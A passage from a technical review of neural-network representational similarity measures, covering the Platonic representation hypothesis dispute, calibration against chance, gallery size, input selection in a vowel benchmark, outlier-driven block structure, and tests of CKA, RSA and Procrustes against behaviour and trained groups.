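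A correlation of 0.45 is still moderate, so "disappears" would be too strong a word for their linear CKA result. Their result for debiased CKA is puzzling. Its chance level is zero for every layer pair, so calibration should subtract very little from it, and Shi and colleagues found that calibration moved its trends by at most 0.06. They measured trends within each family of language models instead of across all of them, but this doesn't obviously explain such a large difference.

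Gröger and colleagues also argue that the distances to neighbours differ between models. Their evidence is that CKA with a very narrow RBF kernel scored close to 1 before calibration and close to 0 after it. With a kernel that narrow, each input is similar only to itself, so the Gram matrix is nearly diagonal. The calibrated score may be close to 0 simply because the kernel leaves almost no similarities between different inputs to compare.

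### A larger gallery

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the closest 1% of the inputs, but with so few pictures, even these may not be very similar to the query. For a photograph of a car, both models might have the same best match because the collection contains only one other car. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) therefore kept the 1,024 original queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections, or galleries. In a large gallery, the best match might be a car in the same pose for a vision model and a caption about the same make of car for a language model, which are both sensible matches but correspond to different pictures.

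One experiment compared the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA. Their 10-nearest-neighbour score fell from 0.135 with a gallery of 1,024 to 0.008 with a gallery of 15 million image–caption pairs from the web. With a single neighbour, the score fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Some decline is inevitable because the chance level also falls, but subtracting chance changes the score by at most 0.009. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much more of their agreement on the same large galleries. When the neighbours always made up the closest 1% of the gallery, the score for images and text stayed stable as well.

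The trend with language ability also depended on this choice. With a million pairs and ten neighbours, better language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2, though they did when the comparison used the closest 1%. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the original experiment measured agreement about broad categories. They interpret the neighbour agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' calibration as reflecting the same coarse overlap, and consider it misleading to call that agreement "local".

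They tested whether the original trend predicts newer language models. It partly did on the tests of language prediction and common sense favoured in the original paper. On tests of science questions, arithmetic, general knowledge and logic, the newer models were much more capable than the old ones but hardly more similar to DINOv2, and the old trend line predicted their scores worse than guessing their average. The vision models stayed fixed, so the test leaves open what would happen if the vision and language models improved together.

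The fine agreement may be missing because captions leave out most of what a picture shows. Koepke and colleagues tested this by having an AI model write captions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into object classes. Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 100–250 words. At that point, CKA between vision and language models had reached 83–92% of its value between two vision models, but RSA had reached only 51–58%.

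The gap between the two measures fits the earlier account of variance. The three largest components had 80% of the weight in CKA, and RSA was highest (0.75) with only those three. It fell to 0.55 as smaller components were added, which each model represents consistently but arranges in its own way. A result from Koepke and colleagues fits less well with the idea that only coarse structure is shared. Among pictures of a single class, RSA between vision and language models reached 77–85% of the level between vision models, so on this relative scale their orderings matched better within classes than overall.

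They also point out that real pictures and texts don't come in one-to-one pairs. When they gave each picture several captions, or each caption several pictures, the neighbour score fell even though they counted any picture or caption from the right source as a match. They treat this as a flaw in the score rather than evidence against convergence.

Shi and colleagues varied gallery size using photographs from another collection. As the gallery grew from 256 to 16,384 photographs, the 10-nearest-neighbour score between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The rate of decline differed between kinds of pairs.

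| Pair | Typical change in the score when the gallery doubles |
|---|---|
| Two copies of one language model, trained from different random starts | −1% |
| Two vision models | −14% |
| A vision model and a language model | −33% |
| Unrelated models | −50% |

They attribute the collapse that Koepke and colleagues found at least partly to the change of scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger gallery. Koepke and colleagues say much the same when they describe the larger gallery as a finer test. The table supports both papers, since a fixed number of neighbours tests something different in each gallery, and at fine scales vision and language models agree less than two vision models do.

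### Relations or distances

CKA covers all the inputs and uses the sizes of inner products, while the neighbour score covers only nearby inputs and ignores sizes. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, from September 2026, separates these two differences by adding a measure that covers all the inputs but ignores sizes. The score is the share of links that two models' **minimum spanning trees** have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs into one network.

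On the same 204 pairs, tree overlap rose with model size after calibration, as the neighbour score did, and the two correlated at 0.97. The paper then adds a requirement that a link or neighbour shared by two models counts fully only if it has the same length in both, relative to the overall spread of distances in each model. With a fairly strict tolerance, under which a 10% mismatch reduces a link's weight to about 0.39, the neighbour score kept 39% of its value and the tree score 35%. With a tolerance ten times stricter, both kept about 6%. The rise with model size also flattened, which is better evidence because a stricter requirement is bound to lower the scores. The paper concludes that models converge on relations between inputs, both nearby and across the whole set, and much less on distances.

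Shi and colleagues replied in October 2026 that the tree carries little information about the whole set. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, because otherwise replacing a longer link from that input with this one would shorten the tree. These nearest-neighbour links make up at least half of any tree, and they made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared in the models Shi and colleagues tested. Tree overlap is therefore mostly the neighbour score with k = 1, which explains the correlation of 0.97. The remaining shared links were more common than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they became more common in larger models. The claim about global relations is therefore much less secure than the claim about neighbours.

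Vision and language models differ mainly in which inputs they place far apart. Models could also share relations but not distances if they put all the distances in the same order but gave them different values. Shi and colleagues prove that this can happen in a small theoretical model, where two learners with different training objectives end up with the same order of distances, and so with the same neighbours and the same tree, while CKA between them stays below 1. They looked for this in real vision and language models but did not find it. After a linear rescaling of the distances, allowing any other order-preserving change explained almost none of the remaining mismatch (about 0.1% or less).

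### Can calibration itself reverse a trend?

Shi and colleagues' most important objection is that the threshold used to calibrate the best layer pair comes from whichever layers have the highest chance level, and these need not be the layers that match best. An invented example shows how this can mislead.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| CKA of the best-matching layers | 0.30 | 0.40 |
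| Chance level of those layers | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Highest chance level of any layers | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Calibrated score of the best layer pair | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Calibrated score of the matching layers alone | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The matching layers are more similar in the large model, and their chance level has not changed. But another layer of the large model has a high effective dimension, which raises the threshold for the whole model and so lowers the calibrated score. This does not affect the neighbour score, because its chance level is the same for all layers.

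They checked whether this happens in four families of language models by computing rank correlations between model size and the best-layer CKA score, averaged over vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In all four families, the threshold followed the highest chance level. Shi and colleagues could predict that level for three of the families from the features of single models. After calibration, the trend remained only in Pythia, where the score grew faster than the threshold. When they fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, calibration did not change the direction of the CKA trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

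Their evidence also has weaknesses. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, and three models fall into perfect order by chance one time in six. On LLaMA-1, the trend also reversed when they calibrated each layer pair before choosing the best, which they had not predicted, so the order of the two steps can't be the whole explanation. The trends were also sensitive to preprocessing. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations before scaling each input's activity to the same length. When Shi and colleagues skipped the clipping, the trends at the middle layer of BLOOMZ changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for the neighbour score. The reversal in the neighbour score is a problem for every position in the dispute, since all of them start from the neighbour trend.

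### What each side claims

| Work | What the models share or converge on | What remains different or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues | A common statistical model of reality | How far differences between kinds of data limit convergence |
| Gröger and colleagues | Which inputs are neighbours | Little evidence of convergence in overall geometry |
| Koepke and colleagues | Broad categories | Images and text differ in their fine arrangement |
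| *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* | Relations between inputs, at small and large scales | Much weaker convergence in distances |
| Shi and colleagues | Different things by different criteria | Global convergence is an open question |

According to Koepke and colleagues, Huh and colleagues already expected alignment to be limited where pictures and captions contain different information, but left open how much this would matter. Phillip Isola, who co-wrote the original paper, discussed the critique with Koepke and colleagues, who thank him for engaging openly with their disagreements.

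More experiments could help resolve several of the disagreements. Testing more model sizes, with fixed layers and standard preprocessing, could show whether CKA rises with ability once chance similarity is removed. Tests with larger galleries could show whether fine-grained agreement between images and text grows as both models improve, even if it starts from 0.008. For now, the evidence for shared coarse structure is strong, but the evidence for convergence in overall geometry is weak and depends heavily on the settings.

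Theoretical results don't settle the dispute, because they differ with the training method. Ziyin and Chuang prove in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* that certain deep linear networks of different sizes, trained on different data with stochastic gradient descent, learn the same representation in every layer up to a rotation. Most of the equally good solutions don't have this property, so it must come from the training method. Shi and colleagues studied a simpler linear network trained by plain gradient descent and found that two runs kept the differences in their random starting weights however much data they received. None of 48 pairs came within 0.01 of a perfect CKA score. Adding weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, made the runs agree. Neither result covers the nonlinear networks in the dispute.

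Other disagreements are about what "convergence" means, and no experiment will resolve them. Koepke and colleagues think that full convergence would require agreement on fine details. By that standard a score of 0.008 is a failure, even though it is thousands of times higher than chance. Someone who takes convergence to mean a trend toward agreement could accept the same score and ask only whether it is rising. Gröger and colleagues call the closest 1% of inputs "local" and Koepke and colleagues call it "coarse", and both descriptions are fair when there are a thousand inputs.

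The meaning of "reality" is also disputed. *Reality and Practice* accepts that models are converging but argues that Plato's philosophy is the wrong way to interpret this. The mathematics behind the hypothesis compares only relations between inputs, and it predicts that models will converge on a statistic of which things occur together in the data. Two models could agree perfectly on that statistic because they learned from similar records of the world, even if those records were inaccurate or incomplete.

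## How the choice of inputs and settings changes the result

Before researchers compute the activation matrices that a similarity measure compares, they choose which inputs to include and, in many studies, how to group them into categories. The measure can't correct these choices. Khaous and Wisniewski measured the effect of these choices with the vowel data mentioned in the first section, and found that some mattered more than the choice between RSA, CKA and Procrustes.

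### Vowels as a known answer

Every vowel has characteristic vocal tract resonances called formants. The two lowest depend mainly on how high and how far back the tongue is, and phoneticians have used them since the 1950s to place vowels on a two-dimensional map. Standard signal processing recovers both frequencies from a recording without using any of the models under test. The distances on this map therefore show how a system that captured the acoustics should arrange the vowels. The map could contain errors, but it isn't biased towards any particular model.

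Khaous and Wisniewski used recordings of people reading aloud in fifteen languages, which range from 5 vowel categories (Spanish) to 28 (English). For each of 27 representations, they averaged the activity over all instances of each vowel, then compared the distances between these averages with the distances between the vowels on the map.

| Type of representation | Number | Median RSA with the vowel map |
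|---|---|---|
| Trained speech and audio models | 8 | 0.90 |
| Spectral features (fixed formulas, no learning) | 3 | 0.85 |
| Neural audio codecs, which compress sound | 4 | 0.84 |
| The four lowest formants as raw numbers | 1 | 0.76 |
| Untrained networks | 9 | 0.50 |
| A vision model shown pictures of the sound, at two frame rates | 2 | 0.33 |

The raw formants include both coordinates of the map but scored only 0.76, so the format of the numbers and the way distances are computed can lower the score a lot.

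The trained models beat the spectral features on all three measures. On each measure, the margin was 7–9% of the gap between an untrained network's score and a perfect score. The measures also ranked the representations in much the same order, as these rank correlations show.

| Measures compared | All 27 | 16 without the untrained networks and vision model | The same 16, English only |
|---|---|---|---|
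| RSA and CKA | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| RSA and Procrustes | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| CKA and Procrustes | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Much of the measures' agreement on all 27 comes from how easy it is to tell trained networks from untrained ones. The measures agree less on comparisons between trained models, which are the comparisons researchers usually want to make.

### Which vowels, and which recordings

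Khaous and Wisniewski tested how the choice of vowels affects the gap between one speech model and one kind of spectral feature. They computed the gap for 500 random sets of English vowels at each of several sizes. The average gap hardly depended on the number of vowels (0.055 with five, 0.059 with all 28). But the gaps from two random five-vowel sets differed by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the 0.0545 gap that both were meant to measure. If the gaps were normally distributed, the spectral features would come out ahead in about a third of the five-vowel sets.

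The number of vowels affects how far we can trust a single result. The standard deviation of the gap fell from 0.144 with five vowels to 0.047 with twelve and 0.023 with twenty. This is partly because two random sets of twenty share about fourteen vowels, while two sets of five usually share one or none.

Keeping only the more realistic random sets, those as spread out as the vowels of real languages, reduced the variation at five vowels by only a fifth. Four statistics describing how well a set covers the map explained only a tenth of the variation overall. A reader who knows only that a study used "twelve well-spread vowels" therefore can't tell which way its choice of vowels shifted the result.

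Merging categories also changes the comparison. When Khaous and Wisniewski grouped the 28 English vowels into 12 categories, the average score rose by 0.077, but the six weakest representations gained 0.12 and the six strongest only 0.03. A strong speech model's lead over its untrained versions fell from 0.317 to 0.224. Coarse categories raise the scores of weak models more, probably because they remove the fine distinctions that weak models get wrong.

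Researchers often discard very short vowels because their formants are hard to measure. Polish was the only language in which the spectral features were ahead, and raising the minimum vowel length from 0 to 100 milliseconds reduced their lead from 0.047 to 0.002. Khaous and Wisniewski had predicted that such a rule would distort the comparison most where it changed the mix of vowels most. The mix changed most in Russian, which shortens many unstressed vowels, but Russian ranked only fourth for the effect on the comparison. Across the fifteen languages, the change in the mix was almost unrelated to the effect on the comparison (a correlation of 0.12), so it seems researchers have to repeat the comparison with different rules to find out how much the rule matters.

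These choices affected the rankings of models less than the gaps, provided there were enough vowels. Rankings of the 16 representations from two random sets of fourteen English vowels correlated at 0.84. Changing the measure from RSA to Procrustes had a larger effect, with a correlation of 0.64 between the two rankings. With only five vowels, the rankings from two random sets correlated at just 0.31. Rankings of languages by how well the models captured each one were less stable, correlating at between 0.43 and 0.79 when the minimum length or the distance changed.

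Very small sets also make scores coarse. Five vowels have only ten distances between them, so an RSA score based on ranks can change only in steps of about 0.012. Four models got exactly the same score on Spanish.

### Distances and layers

RSA lets researchers choose how to measure the distance between activity patterns. Khaous and Wisniewski compared Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two patterns. They tested in five versions whether RSA and CKA scores respond differently as the number of vowels grows. Switching the distance changed the answer in four of them, twice from no to yes and twice from yes to no. CKA's trend didn't change, because its formula fixes how it compares inputs.

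These four reversals show how the measures behave, not which model is best. The rankings of the 27 representations under the two distances correlated at 0.93, so changing the distance reversed a fine distinction but kept the broad ordering.

The choice of layer more clearly affected the comparison between models. The speech models have up to 25 layers and the spectral features have one, so reporting each system's best layer favours the models. Khaous and Wisniewski estimated by simulation that this advantage accounts for 46% of the models' margin over the spectral features.

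The same problem appears in vision, in tests on generated images whose underlying factors are known exactly. With the best layer chosen for each condition, the trained network ResNet-50 scored 0.73 and the raw pixels scored 0.69. When all the models were compared at the same relative depth, ResNet-50 fell to 0.61, below the raw pixels. A fixed depth may suit some models better than others, but choosing each layer on some conditions and scoring it on another also gave 0.61.

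In language models, researchers also have to decide how to combine the activity at different positions in a text. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) compared DeepSeek-V3's activity on English sentences and their Italian translations. CKA, a neighbour score and a third measure all peaked in the same part of the network, whether the activity came from the last token or the last twenty. But when the activity of the last twenty tokens was joined end to end, CKA was also very high in the first layers, where the other two measures were low. Joining the tokens makes the representation twenty times wider, so chance similarity may partly explain the high CKA there.

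### A few extreme inputs

In large image-recognition networks, CKA often makes long runs of consecutive layers look almost identical. These runs appear as blocks when researchers plot the similarity of every pair of layers. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the blocks to a small number of images, so the blocks alone don't establish that the layers are redundant.

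One principal component dominates the layers in a block. Most images hardly vary along this component, but a few lie orders of magnitude further out than the typical image. These images all had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another with the same design but different random starting weights. A plain blue image activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs with blue backgrounds, while a plain white image had much less effect.

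A few images are enough because very large responses can account for most of the variance. Suppose a layer responds to 1,000 images, and ten of the responses are thirty times the usual size and point in the same direction. Those ten images account for about 90% of the variance. Two layers that share a component this large have a CKA of about 0.99 even if nothing else matches, as shown in the section on variance.

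Nguyen and colleagues removed the most extreme images from the evaluation and left the networks unchanged. Removing the top 10% eliminated the blocks in all three networks they examined, and in one of them removing the top 1% was enough. They also tried CKA with other kernels. This weakened the blocks, but every kernel was still sensitive to the extreme images, so changing the kernel had less effect than removing those images.

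The blocks reflect a strong signal about background colour that the layers do pass on, but they do not show that the layers treat most images alike. Training on images with randomly altered colours also reduced the blocks, which is further evidence that colour was the cause.

### Moving one group of inputs

CKA can also fall sharply when the classes remain easy to tell apart. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens when one group of inputs moves away from the rest, with no change inside either group. As the distance grows, linear CKA between the old and new representations approaches

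ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/V × √R

where ρ is the share of inputs that stay in place, m is their average position relative to the centre of all the original points, V is the total original variance, and R is the original participation ratio (the effective number of dimensions).

The formula holds because, once the groups are far apart, almost all of the new Gram matrix's variance comes from the split between them. CKA therefore measures how much of the original arrangement consisted of that split. In network A from the first section, suppose we move dog and truck far away from cat and car along the size unit. Then ρ = ½, ‖m‖² = 1, V = 10 and R = 1.22, which gives a CKA of 0.11. Probes for size and for animals versus vehicles would still be perfect. Moving the animals away from the vehicles instead would give a CKA of 0.994, because that split already accounted for most of the variance.

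A single outlier can have the same effect. With 10,000 inputs and an R of 100, CKA would approach 0.001 as one typical input moved farther and farther away, even though the other 9,999 stayed in place.

Davari and colleagues first tested this on two groups of 10,000 random points, each filling a cube in 1,000 dimensions. Moving one cube farther from the other lowered CKA below 0.2 with a linear kernel and with most RBF kernels. Their description of the local geometry as unchanged is debatable. Two points in the same cube were typically about 13 units apart, but the cubes started only 1.1 units apart, so many points must have had close neighbours in the other cube. Moving the cubes apart separated these neighbours.

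Their second test is more convincing. They took the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and moved the activations for one class in a direction that crossed no boundary between classes. CKA between the original and altered versions fell towards zero, while the same linear classifier remained more than 90% accurate on both.

They also trained networks to produce chosen patterns of CKA between layers, including a Christmas tree and a sword, while keeping their outputs the same. Accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%, compared with 85.9% originally. When they maximised CKA between all layers, training moved some images of one class far from the rest, although the objective did not specify this.

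Ordinary training doesn't optimize for a chosen pattern of CKA scores, such as a Christmas tree, and Davari and colleagues say that some of these changes may not occur in many applications. They recommend the most caution when nobody knows how a model was produced, as with many models downloaded from the internet. It is also reasonable for CKA to change when a class has moved, since the greater variance could affect later training. But a low score isn't evidence that the classes have become harder to separate.

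### Categories can hide individual differences

When an input set contains many categories, agreement about the categories can hide disagreement about individual inputs. Suppose two models are given photographs from ten categories. Half of each model's variance comes from differences between categories. This half is spread equally over nine directions, and the models match perfectly on it. The other half comes from differences within categories. It is spread over 500 directions and is unrelated between the two models. With enough photographs, CKA between the models is 0.98 and NBS is 0.50. On photographs from a single category, both scores would be close to zero.

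*Dogs aren't Cars*, a 2026 workshop paper, used this effect in a competition task to find 1,000 images on which about 141 vision models disagreed as much as possible. The winning entry, described in the Re-Align Workshop's *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, used only pictures of dogs and wild relatives such as wolves. All the models can tell a dog from a car, so leaving out cars removed much of what they agreed on. The average CKA between models was 0.446.

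The team also searched through 6,250 dog pictures for the combination with the lowest CKA, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from using only dogs. A random sample of dog pictures would probably give a higher CKA.

In the other half of the competition, the images were fixed and the task was to choose the twenty most similar models. The Re-Align Workshop's *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph* reports that the same team expected vision Transformers to win, but a group of small convolutional networks won with an average CKA of 0.759. On one of the team's own test sets, the small networks scored 0.65, compared with 0.39 for a group of Transformers. *Dogs aren’t Cars* suggests that small models have little capacity for anything beyond the distinctions that the task requires. This is plausible, but the competition didn't vary capacity while keeping everything else the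 same.

The results of brain studies also depend on the choice of pictures. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* compared three collections of brain scans. In all three, the regions where people's responses agreed most also matched vision models best. But a separate route through the lateral occipitotemporal cortex appeared only in the collections rich in scenes, not in the one that focused on single objects. The collections also differed in their tasks and recording quality, so the pictures may not be the only reason.

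### Different features, same geometry

Two systems can also get a high score because the features they use are correlated in the chosen inputs. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) calls this the **mimic effect**. For example, one system might respond only to how shiny an object is and another only to its shape. If shiny objects in the set also have similar shapes, the RSA score will be high even though the systems respond to different features.

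The simplest example from Dujmović and colleagues compares a system that uses the distance between inputs with one that uses the angle between them. Birds near the point (1, 8) and bicycles near (8, 1) are far apart and lie in different directions from the origin, so the two systems arrange them similarly. Dogs near (1, 1) and aeroplanes near (8, 8) are also far apart but lie in the same direction, so the systems arrange them differently. Dujmović and colleagues call this the **modulation effect**: the similarity between two systems can change with the inputs even when the systems stay the same.

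They then tested trained networks. One learned to classify ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Others learned from copies in which a single pixel revealed the class, and these networks relied on the pixel so heavily that they did little better than chance without it. For one of them, the researchers placed the pixels so that the distances between them matched the distances between classes in the ordinary network. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between this network and the ordinary one was about as high as between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when they used other pixel positions or removed the pixel.

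The same method worked with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. Dujmović and colleagues chose positions for a small white patch so that the distances between them matched the distances between the animals' responses to eight categories. A network that relied on the patch matched the recordings as well as a network trained on natural images did.

These positions were chosen to produce a high score, which doesn't happen in natural images. In their last experiment, the researchers therefore placed the pixels using only the hierarchy of the categories, without any brain data. They put the pixels for living things close together and, within that group, put the face pixels closer to each other than to the body pixels. The resulting networks still matched human brain responses as well as an ordinary network did, while randomly placed pixels gave a worse match. Many real features,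 such as colour and texture, could follow the same hierarchy. The experiment makes it plausible that these features inflate published scores, but doesn't establish that they do.

One remedy is to remove the similarity that the inputs have before any network processes them. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, subtract from each network's Gram matrix K the part that the inputs' own Gram matrix K₀ can predict:

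K − αK₀

where α is the multiple of K₀ that leaves the smallest remainder. They then compare the remainders, after an adjustment that turns each one into a valid Gram matrix.

In one example, they compared the first layers of two networks with randomised weights, and also compared the first layers of two trained networks, one of which was a further-trained version of the other. Ordinary CKA gave 0.99 for the random pair and 0.95 for the related pair. After the correction, the scores were 0.43 and 0.72, so the ranking reversed.

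The correction works mainly near the input. At the fourth of the networks' eight stages, corrected CKA distinguished every related pair from random ones, while ordinary CKA distinguished 0% or 28%, depending on how the random networks were made. From the fifth stage on, corrected CKA distinguished almost none. Subtracting pixel similarity also wouldn't remove a more abstract confound, such as a shared hierarchy of categories. And if the question is whether two networks preserve the structure of their inputs, the correction removes the similarity that should be measured.

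### When a better measure helps

Khaous and Wisniewski are right that a better measure can't fix a confounded input set. If two systems arrange the inputs in the same way for different reasons, any measure based only on the arrangement will give a high score. A better measure also can't make a sample of five vowels representative of twenty-eight.

But changing only the measure can also reverse a result. In the section on variance, CKA and NBS ranked candidates A and B in opposite orders on identical inputs, and Cloos and colleagues found such reversals in recordings from monkeys. A 2025 abstract from CCN, a neuroscience conference, reports that Procrustes and linear CKA matched behaviour better than linear prediction did.

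The vowel map has only two dimensions, both scaled to the same variance, so measures that weight large and small components differently are less likely to give different results there than in a layer where one component has 90% of the variance. Even so, changing the measure reordered the trained models in English more than changing a set of fourteen vowels did.

The measure therefore probably matters more when the input set is large and varied, the models are of similar quality, and their variances are very unequal. The inputs probably matter more when there are few of them, a few extreme ones dominate, or the features of interest always occur together.

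A careful choice of inputs can also make up for a weakness in the measure. Silencing the size unit of network A barely changed CKA because size accounted for so little of the variance. If the inputs were animals that differed only in size, all the variance in the original layer would come from size. The silenced layer would then respond identically to every input, which would make the loss obvious. This works only if the researcher already knows which property to test.

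### Reporting and checking the inputs

Khaous and Wisniewski end with a checklist, and the other experiments suggest a few additions.

- List the categories or inputs individually, because summary statistics don't reveal how the selection affects the result.
- State the rule for including inputs, and repeat the comparison with other reasonable rules.
- Compare models at the same relative depth, or say that each score comes from the best layer.
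- Remove the inputs with the largest activity and recompute the score, as Nguyen and colleagues did.
- Test several kinds of input set, including one with many categories and one with a single category.
- Change one feature of the inputs at a time. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* argues that comparisons between networks and brains need such manipulated images.

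Using more inputs from the same collection makes a score more precise but doesn't remove bias in the collection. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images from ImageNet. CKA with a narrow RBF kernel varied slightly more than linear CKA even with 30,000 images, because it depends on fine details of individual images.

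Khaous and Wisniewski also recommend checking the numerical precision. Some untrained networks responded so similarly to all the vowels that rounding errors determined the order of the smallest distances. Switching from single to double precision raised one RSA score from 0.794 to 0.891. The increase was larger than the gap between the trained speech models and the spectral features, although it affected a layer they didn't use in their results.

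## Testing the measures against behaviour, brains and known answers

The vowel map gave researchers an independent answer to check similarity scores against. Most comparisons between networks have no such answer, so anyone who tests a measure must first decide which representations should count as similar, and which measure looks best depends on that decision. Some researchers decide by how the networks behave, and others by how the networks were trained or which brain area a recording came from.

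### Sensitivity and specificity

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Frances Ding, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Jacob Steinhardt used two criteria from statistics to judge similarity measures. A good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and ignore changes that don't (specificity). They tested linear CKA, Procrustes distance and projection-weighted CCA, a version of CCA that gives more weight to the directions that contribute most to the activity.

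The specificity test compared pairs of BERT language models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. Layer 7 of one model should resemble layer 7 of the other more than it resembles distant layers of its own model. Projection-weighted CCA put the two seventh layers further apart than layer 7 and any other layer of the same model. CKA did much better, placing the other model's layer 7 closer than layers 4 and 10 of the same model. Under Procrustes distance, the other model's layer 7 was closer only than same-model layers at least four or five layers away.

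To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a probe to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted a deletion as detectable once it changed the score more than a new random seed did.

| Measure | Components deleted before the change is detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
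| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe scored 80% on the intact layer, where guessing would give 50%. A version of this 768-unit layer with only about 23 components left was no more different from the original, as measured by CKA, than the same layer from a second training run. CKA was the best measure in the specificity test and the worst in this one, and projection-weighted CCA was the reverse.

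Ding and colleagues then replaced these pass-or-fail tests with a correlation. In each set of representations, they took the most accurate one as the reference and checked whether representations further from it also differed more from it in accuracy. These are the rank correlations for five of their six language tests.

| What varies | Ability tested | CKA | Procrustes | Projection-weighted CCA |
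|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer depth | Probe for positive or negative reviews | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Seed and number of components deleted | The same probe | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs that share words but not meaning | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences that need arithmetic | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

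Procrustes distance came first in only one of the six tests but was never last, and the paper recommends it for this consistency. The averages over the six tests give little reason to prefer it, because they are close (0.58 for Procrustes, 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for projection-weighted CCA). The deletion test favours measures that give weight to small components, because it deletes the smallest components first.

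The third row is the most relevant to predicting failures. It covers 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned with different seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their accuracy was about equal on ordinary sentences but ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on the misleading pairs. Although the measures used only activity on ordinary sentences, their scores correlated with accuracy on the misleading pairs. So some differences between seeds matter, and a measure that ignored them all would be too specific. No measure was of much use on the last two rows, though.

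### Agreement with behaviour

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, applied a similar standard to vision. They compared 19 models using eight similarity measures. For each of 20 image datasets, they also trained a linear classifier on each model's activity and compared the classifiers' decisions, for instance by checking whether two models' classifiers misclassified the same images.

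The statistic **d′** shows how well each measure separates groups of models. It is the difference between the average similarity within groups and between groups, divided by the typical spread of the scores. Procrustes separated trained from untrained models with a d′ of 3.73, compared with 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for linear prediction. A soft-matching distance, which pairs up individual units and allows one unit to be shared among several partners, best separated convolutional networks from Transformers, with a d′ of 1.61.

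Bo and colleagues used behavioural comparisons to help decide which of these separations matters more. Every behavioural measure separated trained from untrained models (d′ of 1.68 or higher), but none separated the architectures well (d′ of 0.61 or lower). Bo and colleagues therefore prefer the similarity measures that rank pairs of models in the same order as the behavioural measures.

| Measure | Average correlation with behavioural similarity |
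|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear prediction | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Linear prediction probably does badly because it is too flexible. A trained network can predict an untrained one's activity quite well, so the score stays high even though the two networks behave very differently.

Some of the agreement in the table probably comes from the untrained models, which differ from the trained ones both in behaviour and internally. Untrained networks similarly raised the agreement between measures in the vowel study. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only coarse distinctions, and that another way of reading out the activity could favour other measures. They also don't want a similarity measure to match behaviour exactly, because two networks can compute the same outputs in different ways.

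### Models trained to differ

Instead of observing behaviour, researchers can train groups of models differently and check whether a measure recovers the groups. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, built the broadest set of such tests, with 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (items joined by links, such as papers that cite one another). Two of their six tests compare similarity with the models' accuracy or outputs. Another checks that layers further apart in a model look less similar. The other three use groups of models:

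- some learned from correct labels and others from labels that were partly or wholly random;
- some learned from inputs with a shortcut, an added hint that gives away the label, and the reliability of the hint varied between groups;
- some saw more artificially altered training examples than others.

These results are for the image network ResNet18 and for BERT on film reviews. A score of 1 means models from the same group always looked more alike than models from different groups. Neighbour overlap is the nearest-neighbour score that divides by the length of the combined list.

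| Groups differ in | Linear CKA | Procrustes | RSA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images: random labels | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Images: shortcuts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Images: altered examples | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Text: random labels | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Text: shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Text: altered examples | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

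All four measures recovered the shortcut groups perfectly in the image network, but none of the 24 measures scored above 0.64 in BERT. Detecting shortcuts matters because a model that relies on a hint may do well in testing and fail when the hint is gone.

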